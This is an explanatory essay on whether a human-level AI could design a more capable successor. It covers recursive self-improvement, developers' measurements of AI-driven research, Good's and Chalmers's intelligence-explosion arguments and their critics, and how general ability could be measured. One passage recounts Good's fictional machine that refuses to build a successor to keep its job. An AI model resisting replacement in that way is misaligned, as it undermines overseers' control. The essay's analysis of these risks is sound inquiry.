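# Could a human-level AI design a more capable successor, and how would "superhuman" be measured?

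## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI system helps make a better one, which then contributes more to the next. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician Irving John Good described a machine able to redesign itself repeatedly, as Scientific American recounts in *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* In 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are among the companies building the most capable AI systems, and they publish measurements of how much their current systems contribute to the next ones.

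The claim is that an AI about as capable as a person could design a more capable one, which could do the same in turn, and that enough repetitions would produce an AI that clearly exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a version of this claim about his company's product, saying that each new Claude could be "built by the version before it, without human involvement" (quoted by Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*).

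That is really three claims, and they need different evidence:

1. *The successor claim*: a human-level AI can build something better than itself.
2. *The measurement claim*: "better" refers to a quantity that people can measure.
3. *The compounding claim*: each step feeds the next, and the steps continue until the result is superhuman.

Any one of them can hold where another fails. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned by playing millions of games against itself and eventually beat the earlier versions that had defeated the world's best players. Its progress was easy to measure by games won, and its gains built on one another. But AlphaGo Zero didn't design anything, because it followed a training procedure that DeepMind's engineers had written.

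An AI could also build a better successor even if later gains soon shrink to almost nothing. Suppose the first successor is 10% more capable than its designer, the second is 5% more capable than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. However many rounds follow, no successor will be more than about 21% more capable than the original AI. With a steady 10% gain per round, capability would more than double in eight rounds. The successor claim is true in both cases, but the compounding claim could be true only in the second. These percentages are meaningful only if the measurement claim holds.

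Compounding can also shorten the time between models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a company that hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI and so gets the next model sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives faster still. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

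People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and Anthropic says it has not reached that point. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, uses the term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. By that definition, recursive self-improvement started some time ago. The definition at the start of this section falls between the two. It requires AI's contribution to grow from one system to the next, but leaves open how much people do along the way.

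### How developers make a frontier system

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Its core is a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a program uses to turn an input into an output. Making and using one takes computing power (compute) in four places.

In pre-training, the first stage, engineers assemble trillions of words of text and code, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The standard estimate of the computation required is 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only that fraction. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would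 need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions and finishes tasks. Developers train the model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempts, and a program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the check might be whether the code passes its tests. Generating the attempts can take a large part of the compute, so the total compute depends on how many tasks the developer uses and how long each attempt runs.

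Running the model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, or 4 × 10¹¹ for the invented model. Pre-training it therefore takes about as much compute as having it write 60 trillion tokens. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of that compute, but developers also run models as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, sometimes for hours and sometimes with many agents running at once.

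Experiments also use compute. Before committing to a large training run, researchers test changes on smaller models and carry forward the ones that help. If each experiment uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, a thousand experiments use as much as the final run.

These uses compete because the same chips can often serve any of them. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), doesn't split the company's compute between the four, but it shows how readily compute moves from one job to another. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models in the same category of work rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

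### Four things "designing a successor" can mean

A successor is a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design. An AI could help in at least four ways, which differ greatly in cost, speed and what they improve.

Of the ways to build a successor, editing the program around a fixed model takes the fewest resources. A working AI system consists of a model plus ordinary software that gives it instructions, tools, a memory and rules for when to try again. An AI can rewrite that software in minutes. The model's weights don't change, so any gain comes from using the same model better. Self-modification means that an AI changes its own program, tools or weights rather than building a separate system.

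An AI could instead train a new model, which means choosing the size and the data, launching the run, watching for faults over weeks or months, and post-training the result. It might do all of this by following a recipe that people wrote, as an engineer can run a factory without having invented the process.

Improving the recipe, by contrast, means finding a better algorithm, better data, more efficient code or anything else that gets more ability from the same compute. This is called software progress. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether a group of Claude agents could make this kind of progress on an open problem, how a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers.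 The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method did not transfer cleanly from small models to models at production scale, so it had not yet produced a better successor.

Lastly, an AI could help design chips. Better chips give every later system more compute for the same money or electricity, but the benefit comes slowly because the chips have to be made and installed before anyone can train a model on them.

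The claim that "AI is now building AI" could refer to any of the four. Showing that an AI can rewrite its own tools does not establish whether it can train a better model.

### Who does this work, and how much of it an AI does

Building a frontier model takes a team. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. It uses a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI to sort their work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and the hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. A failure in any phase can delay the others.

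An AI "about as able as a person" would match only one member of a research staff, even if that person were an excellent researcher. Anyone who claims that a human-level AI could design its successor therefore has to say how many copies are at work and how much compute they have.

They also have to say what people still do. AI *assists* when a person does the task and the AI supplies pieces of it. Anthropic's staff used early chatbots this way, copying short snippets of generated code into their own files.

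AI *does the work under human direction* when a person sets the goal and judges the result, and the AI carries out the steps in between. Anthropic compares the wide range of such work to how an employee's assignments change with experience, from fixing a specific broken button to finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. OpenAI's "automated research intern", a goal the company says it reached in September 2026, fits this category because it is defined as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The direction is often close. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

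AI *does it alone* when it also chooses which problems to work on and decides which results to trust and when to scale up or stop. The supervision experiment did not meet this standard because people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, although the agents designed every experiment. OpenAI's next target, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, would not meet it either, because the company describes a system that works under human supervision.

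The degree can vary from task to task inside one company. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working without help completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for serving models. Even the 79% counts as work under direction, because a researcher chose to hand over each task.

It can vary within one task, too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea and said AI helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models,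 colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. It is hard to say who designed something in a case like the Codex suggestion, and knowing what percentage of the code AI wrote does not settle the question.

### Human-level and superhuman

A human-level AI does nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a person, but this definition is incomplete unless it specifies which person. Writers use the term for an AI that matches the median adult, a typical expert in each field, or the best person in each field. These three AIs would bring very different skills to designing a successor; most adults, for example, have never trained a neural network.

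A superhuman AI clearly exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is also what most writers mean by "superintelligence". AlphaGo Zero was narrowly superhuman because it beat everyone at one game. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a looser term. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. That is a higher bar than matching the median adult, but a lower one than beating the best people at nearly everything.

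Real systems do not fit neatly into any of these levels. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier models "jagged", meaning that they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

AI research itself supplies an example. With each new model, Anthropic repeats one test. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the starting speed. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The multiple depends heavily on how much slack the original code had, so the comparison with the person tells more than the 52 does.)

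Anthropic also took 127 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had made a strong next move, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. On 129 other moments, where the researcher had gone off course, it preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Neither set is a fair sample of researchers' decisions, since Anthropic picked one for good moves and the other for bad ones, and the judge was also a Claude model. Still, the same family of models was far better than skilled people at tuning code and usually worse than a good researcher's better decisions about what to try next, so there is no single answer to whether such a system is human-level at AI research.

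### The division of labour in late 2026

By November 2026, AI was doing much of the work on its own successors. By Anthropic's count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People were still directing the work, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* lists their tasks as selecting research goals, validating results and overseeing the computing infrastructure.

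The closest outside look is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before October 2025. But METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

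OpenAI's position was similar. In the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its risk framework. In the report it published the day the model came out, OpenAI also wrote that "humans are still central to AI development".

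## Checking the argument that human level is enough

### Good's argument starts above human level

Good's argument is short enough to set out in full. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected "ultraintelligent" machines to design every machine that came after them. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
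2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, which would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 needs a further argument, because the definition makes the machine a better designer than any person, but an explosion requires it to design something better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) provides that argument. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it can be no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer than people can design a machine that exceeds that limit and is therefore better than itself.

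Good's argument concerns a machine that is already superhuman, so the step from human level needs a separate argument. An AI that is exactly as good at design as the people who built it can design whatever they can. Since they designed it, it can design its own equal, but Good's premises don't imply that it can design anything better.

Even an ultraintelligent machine might not use its ability to design a better one. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it doesn't want to lose its job. His best-known claim, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

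### Chalmers's step from human level

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument with the human-level stage included. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. His argument assumes that there are no "defeaters", which are disasters, active prevention, and a lack of motivation like that of the machine in Good's story.

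An AI+ is already superhuman or close to it, so the question of whether human-level AI leads to superhuman AI is mainly about the step from AI to AI+. Much of the philosophical dispute is about the step to AI++, which takes far more growth.

Chalmers's case for AI+ rests on an "extendible method", his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation, or closely simulating a brain in software, has a similar problem because a more accurate simulation of a person is still only as intelligent as that person. Machine learning, which produces frontier models, looks extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

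But in this argument people extend the method, so a superhuman AI could appear as Chalmers expects without the human-level AI having designed anything. The argument supports the successor claim only if we add that the human-level AI could take over these people's work.

The method could also stop working at about human level, either because human intelligence is near a maximum or because people can't create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds both unlikely. The second worry has some basis for current models, though, because pre-training uses human writing as its target, and it is an open question how far past human ability that can take a model.

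From AI+ onward, Chalmers relies on the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write G(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) for the highest intelligence that x could design. The argument then has two conditions:

- People can design something above their own level: G′(people) > G(people).
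- If system a is more intelligent than system b, its best design is ahead by at least the same ratio: G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose people build a system δ times as intelligent as they are. By the second condition, that system's best design is at least δ times as intelligent as people's best design, so it is also at least δ times as intelligent as the system itself. After n generations, intelligence has risen by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold rise takes at most 49 generations.

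The thesis only has to be true of one kind of AI, for as many generations as it takes to reach the goal. G could also be something other than intelligence, such as programming ability, provided that the other abilities people care about rise along with it.

### When each gain is smaller than the last

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. His example is the halving series described earlier, which levels off about 21% above its starting point. The results are very different if the gains shrink more slowly. In every row below, the designer's capability is set to 1 and the first successor is 10% more capable.

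| Size of each later gain | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the one before | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 90% of the one before | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 99% of the one before | 2.49 | 45 | about 17,000 |
| Same as the one before | 2.59 | 117 | none |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 1.33 | 1.56 | none |

If the first gain is g and each later gain is a fixed fraction f of the one before, with f below 1, the gains add up to a finite total of g/(1 − f). Capability can then never exceed e raised to that total. If f equals 1, capability has no ceiling.

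A ceiling can still be very high. If each generation's gain is 1% smaller than the last, capability converges to about 17,000 times its starting level. Growth without a ceiling can also be too slow to matter. In the last row, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Capability would eventually pass any level, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. Showing that returns diminish, or that they don't diminish to nothing, is therefore not enough. Someone has to find out how quickly the gains shrink, which can't be worked out from the argument alone.

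The length of a generation matters as much. At one generation per year, a steady 10% gain takes 49 years to produce a hundredfold rise. Chalmers describes a much faster case, in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and also runs twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. (Physical limits would end the process well before that.)

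### Why human level might suffice anyway

If a human-level AI exists, then people built it, so designing one can't require a superhuman mind. The same number of AIs, with the same equipment and able to do everything those people did, should be able to do whatever the people would have done next. If the method can be extended, that next step would be building a better AI.

Once one human-level AI exists, its owner can also run as many copies as the available chips allow, and if the AI matches the best researcher in the field, so does every copy. Pre-training the hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters uses as much compute as writing 60 trillion tokens. If that took 100 days, the same chips could afterwards write about 600 billion tokens a day. If an AI needs 10 million tokens to do one day of a researcher's work, the copies would do 60,000 days of research work every day. The 10 million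 is a guess, chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, and the copies would also need compute for their experiments. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the copies would add the equivalent of 600 researchers.

The copies could also think faster than people, which helps only if the speed of thinking limits research. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, denied that it does in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", writing that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers with a thought experiment in which AI researchers' brains run a thousand times faster but their computers are ordinary. Yudkowsky guesses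 that progress might be only 50 times faster, since experiments would still take time, but he can't believe that it would stay the same.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, does similar arithmetic but reaches the opposite conclusion. He notes that if only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster.

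The same formula is behind both figures. If a share s of the working time can't be shortened and everything else goes k times faster, the whole process goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. With k at 1,000, Thorstad's fixed share of one-tenth gives a speed-up of just under 10. Yudkowsky's guess of 50 is right only if the fixed share is about 2%. If researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs, the speed-up can't exceed 2, however fast they think.

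The bottleneck objection is mathematically correct, and the dispute is about the size of s. Researchers can measure s today, but the measurement doesn't simply carry over to a laboratory of AIs. People choose their current mix of thinking and experimenting because their own time is scarce, and as the MIRI reply points out, sped-up researchers would pick smaller experiments that finish sooner.

### AlphaGo Zero and the limits of its designers

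The example of Go answers a different doubt, about whether designers can build something better than themselves at all. The original AlphaGo began with a large archive of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero used a simpler design and no archive, and was far beyond human level after three days of playing against itself. The MIRI reply points out that no one could have reinvented the game alone and then beaten the world's best players. People can therefore build systems that do a task better than any person can.

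Go programs that beat their designers are a counterexample to the general claim that a design can't surpass its designer. They are much weaker evidence about AI research. The rules of Go determine who won every game, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. But a team testing whether a new training method works at full scale may have to pay for a long training run, and may still disagree about what the result means.

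AlphaGo Zero also doesn't support the proportionality thesis. Its skill at Go (G in Chalmers's notation) rose enormously, while its ability to design Go programs (G′) stayed at zero.

### One mind is not a laboratory

Another objection in Chollet's essay identifies a real weakness. He argues that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, using books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people, and that no individual could do it. He concludes that a future AI, like an individual human, could not build its own superior.

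This objection to the argument's logic is right when applied to a single human-level AI. Chalmers's proof takes "us" as the first designer in the chain. "Us" means thousands of specialists with decades of accumulated results, but his definition of AI+ compares a machine with one very intelligent person. An AI could be more intelligent than any one researcher and still be a worse designer than all of them together, in which case the chain would stop after its first step.

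In its reply, MIRI argues that Chollet's premise is too broad. If no single system could get much further than civilisation on any problem, the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero would have been impossible. These examples refute the universal claim, but Chollet could still make the narrower claim that AI design is one of the problems that take a civilisation to solve, and we can't tell from two board games whether that is true.

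Copying is the better answer, because a developer with one human-level AI can run a whole staff of them. It is harder to say whether a staff of copies would equal a staff of people, and one of Yudkowsky's examples makes it look doubtful. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses the game to show that one slightly better mind can beat a crowd, so an AI needn't match civilisation's total brainpower. But the game is equally a reason to think that a crowd of human-level AIs may fail where one better researcher would succeed. He blames the crowd's inefficiency on slow human speech, which AIs might avoid by exchanging information directly.

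Copies of one AI are less varied than Kasparov's opponents were. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that improvement needs diverse inputs, whereas current agents are many instances of the same trained model and tend to converge on the same tasks. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine learning papers and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they stuck with approaches that had plainly failed.

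This is evidence that the agents in the experiment were not human-level at research, since good researchers do give up on failed approaches. The experiment can't show what agents without that fault would achieve. The lack of diversity, however, could persist even in an AI that matches the best researcher in every respect. A thousand copies of one excellent scientist might all overlook the same thing. Developers could train several different models or give each copy different experience, and they can test whether that would be enough.

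A company could also have a vast number of human-level AIs without having a superhuman one. Ord points out that in some recent models of recursive self-improvement, AIs do research as well as people and only their computational efficiency improves. As it improves, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who improve efficiency further, but none of them becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, because the AIs could also work on increasing their intelligence.

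### Does intelligence depend too much on its surroundings?

Chollet also rejects the idea of general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He infers from this that every intelligence, including human intelligence, specialises in some set of problems.

The theorem is true, but the average includes worlds with no patterns, where a thousand past sunrises would be no guide to tomorrow. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. The MIRI reply uses coin flips to show this. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the bias from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of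 being heads. With 150 heads and 75 tails, that comes to 151/227, or about two-thirds. Within a few hundred flips, the rule does almost as well on the 73% coin as the method that always says 73%, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still and would notice if the flips repeated a fixed sequence. Chollet's theorem leaves plenty of room above human level, so this objection fails on logic alone.

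Chollet's claim about environments is more substantial. A clever person who grew up in the jungle wouldn't invent much, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its problems. He infers that a superhuman brain in ordinary surroundings wouldn't achieve much more than a clever person does.

Yudkowsky replies that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a different design could do. Nobody could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the smartest chimpanzees. So the evidence from human geniuses can't establish Chollet's conclusion. But an AI still has to learn from something. AlphaGo Zero needed only three days because a computer could simulate its whole environment. Experiments are needed to find out how much real-world experience an AI needs to become a better AI researcher, and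 how quickly it can get that experience.

### Whether growth would last

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this would require a long period of accelerating growth, and that such periods tend to end. For example, in a well-known 1960 model, world population reached infinity by 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

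He expects AI research to slow because good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Chollet makes a similar point about science in general, saying that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. The MIRI reply broadly concedes this for recent history, but attributes it to human bureaucracies and predicts that a single unified AI would avoid the problem. It offers no measurements to support either idea.

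Thorstad's strongest historical case is semiconductor research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, because companies kept putting more labour and capital into the research. Falling productivity slows progress only if effort doesn't grow enough to make up for it. In recursive self-improvement, better AI supplies more of the effort. The outcome depends on whether each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires. Thorstad's objection leaves that open, and it has to be estimated.

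Another of Thorstad's reasons depends on how one measures progress. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had already noted that rescaling the measure of intelligence can make his own argument succeed or fail.

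Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for proportionality is stronger. Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance, to show that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that the pattern would continue. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. The example therefore doesn't connect intelligence with design ability in the way the thesis requires. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case for the proportionality thesis, and this criticism leaves it a conjecture with very little evidence.

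How much falling research productivity matters depends on how much the AI has to improve. Thorstad concedes that it may not seriously threaten work that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An AI that already matches the best people in every field might need to go only that far to become superhuman. One that matches the median adult has much further to go, and would first have to learn to do AI research.

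## Deciding what kind of quantity general ability is

Chalmers's proportionality thesis compares ratios of intelligence, which makes sense only if one system can be twice as intelligent as another, just as one object can be twice as heavy as another. Any claim that one AI is "10% more capable" than another makes the same assumption.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished between concepts that sort things (warm), concepts that compare them (warmer) and concepts that measure them (20 degrees). As Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, he also held that when scientists replace a loose everyday concept with an exact one, the new concept is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they departed from ordinary usage but got a more useful category. A scale of general ability should likewise be judged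 by whether it supports the statements people want to make with it.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946. An ordinal scale records only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences, but its unit and zero are conventions, as in Celsius. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, only the unit is a convention, because zero means there is none of the quantity.

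A statement about a quantity is meaningful only if it stays true when we switch to another, equally good set of numbers.

| Scale | What we may change | "More able" | "Gained as much as last year" | "Twice as able" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | anything that keeps the order | yes | no | no |
| Interval | the unit and the zero | yes | yes | no |
| Ratio | the unit | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a developer's models score 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the order but turns two equal gains into gains of 300 and 500. If the scores only rank the models, the squares are just as good as the originals, and there is no fact about whether progress was steady or speeding up. If the scores are instead like temperatures in Celsius, converting them to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86. The gains are still equal, but the second number is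 no longer twice the first.

Although a test score can be zero, the ratio between two models' scores doesn't measure their relative ability, because it depends on which questions the test includes. A model with 80 correct answers has twice as many as a model with 40. If the examiner adds 40 easy questions that both can answer, the scores become 120 and 80, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 although neither model has changed. IQ ratios don't measure relative intelligence either. IQ is a person's rank among other people, converted to a bell curve centred on 100, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

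Elo ratings come closer to an interval scale. Only the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict their results, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change the predictions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, is an attempt at a similar scale for general ability.

The claim that a successor is better than its designer requires only that the two can be ranked. Saying that each successor gains half as many points as the one before requires an interval scale, and Chalmers's thesis requires a ratio scale. Evidence good enough to show that a successor is better than its designer may therefore be useless for showing that improvements compound.

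### When one system is clearly above another

Ability also comes in several kinds, so it is not always clear which of two systems is more able. Suppose system A scores 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 on three abilities, and system B scores 6, 6 and 8. One system is clearly above another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Neither A nor B is above the other, though a system that scored 9, 9 and 8 would be above both. A list of abilities therefore gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of systems have no ranking.

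Such ties become common as the list grows. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each of ten unrelated abilities, one of them would lead on all ten in only about one comparison in 500.

Ranking A against B requires combining each one's three scores into a single number. A leads on the arithmetic mean, 7.0 to 6.7, but B leads on the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores), 6.6 to 6.2. With the arithmetic mean, an extra point in one ability makes up for a missing point in any other. With the geometric mean, equal percentage increases have the same effect, so raising A's 3 to 4 raises the mean as much as raising one of its 9s to 12.

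The ranking also depends on the weights. If a weighted arithmetic mean gives the first two abilities equal weight, B leads once the third ability's weight exceeds 37.5%, which is not far above the one-third it would have if all three counted equally.

Using either mean also requires an assumption about the scales. If the examiner marks the third ability out of 20, A has 9, 9 and 6 and B has 6, 6 and 16, so B now leads on the arithmetic mean. The ranking by geometric mean stays the same, because both systems' results rise by the same factor, but it depends on the scales having a true zero. Adding 10 points to every original score puts A ahead on the geometric mean, by 16.7 to 16.6.

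Averaging is even harder to justify when scores are ordinal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes rating an AI 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain and averaging the results. Under equal weights, an AI that scores 1 in one domain and 0 in another ties with an AI that scores 0.5 in both. If the middle level were set at 0.6 instead, the second AI would score higher, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either number because it only ranks the levels.

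### The dispute over a definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and proficiency of its cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. The theory puts narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and a general factor at the top. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 points to the AGI score, so a score of 100 means AGI.

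| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 at everything on the list and better at seven of them, so it clearly ranks above GPT-4 with no need for a mean. The dispute is about how far GPT-5 was from human level, which depends on the mean.

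Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strengths hide a total failure, such as the zero for memory storage. He uses the family of generalised means,

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities and p sets how far one ability can make up for another. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. (Systems A and B change places at about p = 0.5.) Instead of choosing one p, Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score drops from 58, a slightly different total from the one above, to 24. GPT-4's drops from 27 to 7.

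GPT-5's score of 24 is sensitive to how Fourati handles its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing it with a hundredth of full marks would give about 39. Fourati also considers a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, but its score on Fourati's measure is about 55. That increase, from one ability out of ten, is larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same measure.

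Fourati points out that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to the 18% that its strongest version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because the two percentages have different zeros and units, and an easier puzzle test would have matched a more lenient mean.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all abilities equally. He argues that an AI that retains nothing between sessions lacks something essential to intelligence, while a slow AI can still learn and reason. He suggests basing the weights partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. His illustrative weights, which he offers as a starting point that others should revise, give reasoning 14%, speed 6% and memory storage only 7%. Applied to the scores above, they raise GPT-5 from 57 to 64 because they count its missing memory for less than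 Hendrycks and colleagues do, even though his main example implies that missing memory should count for more.

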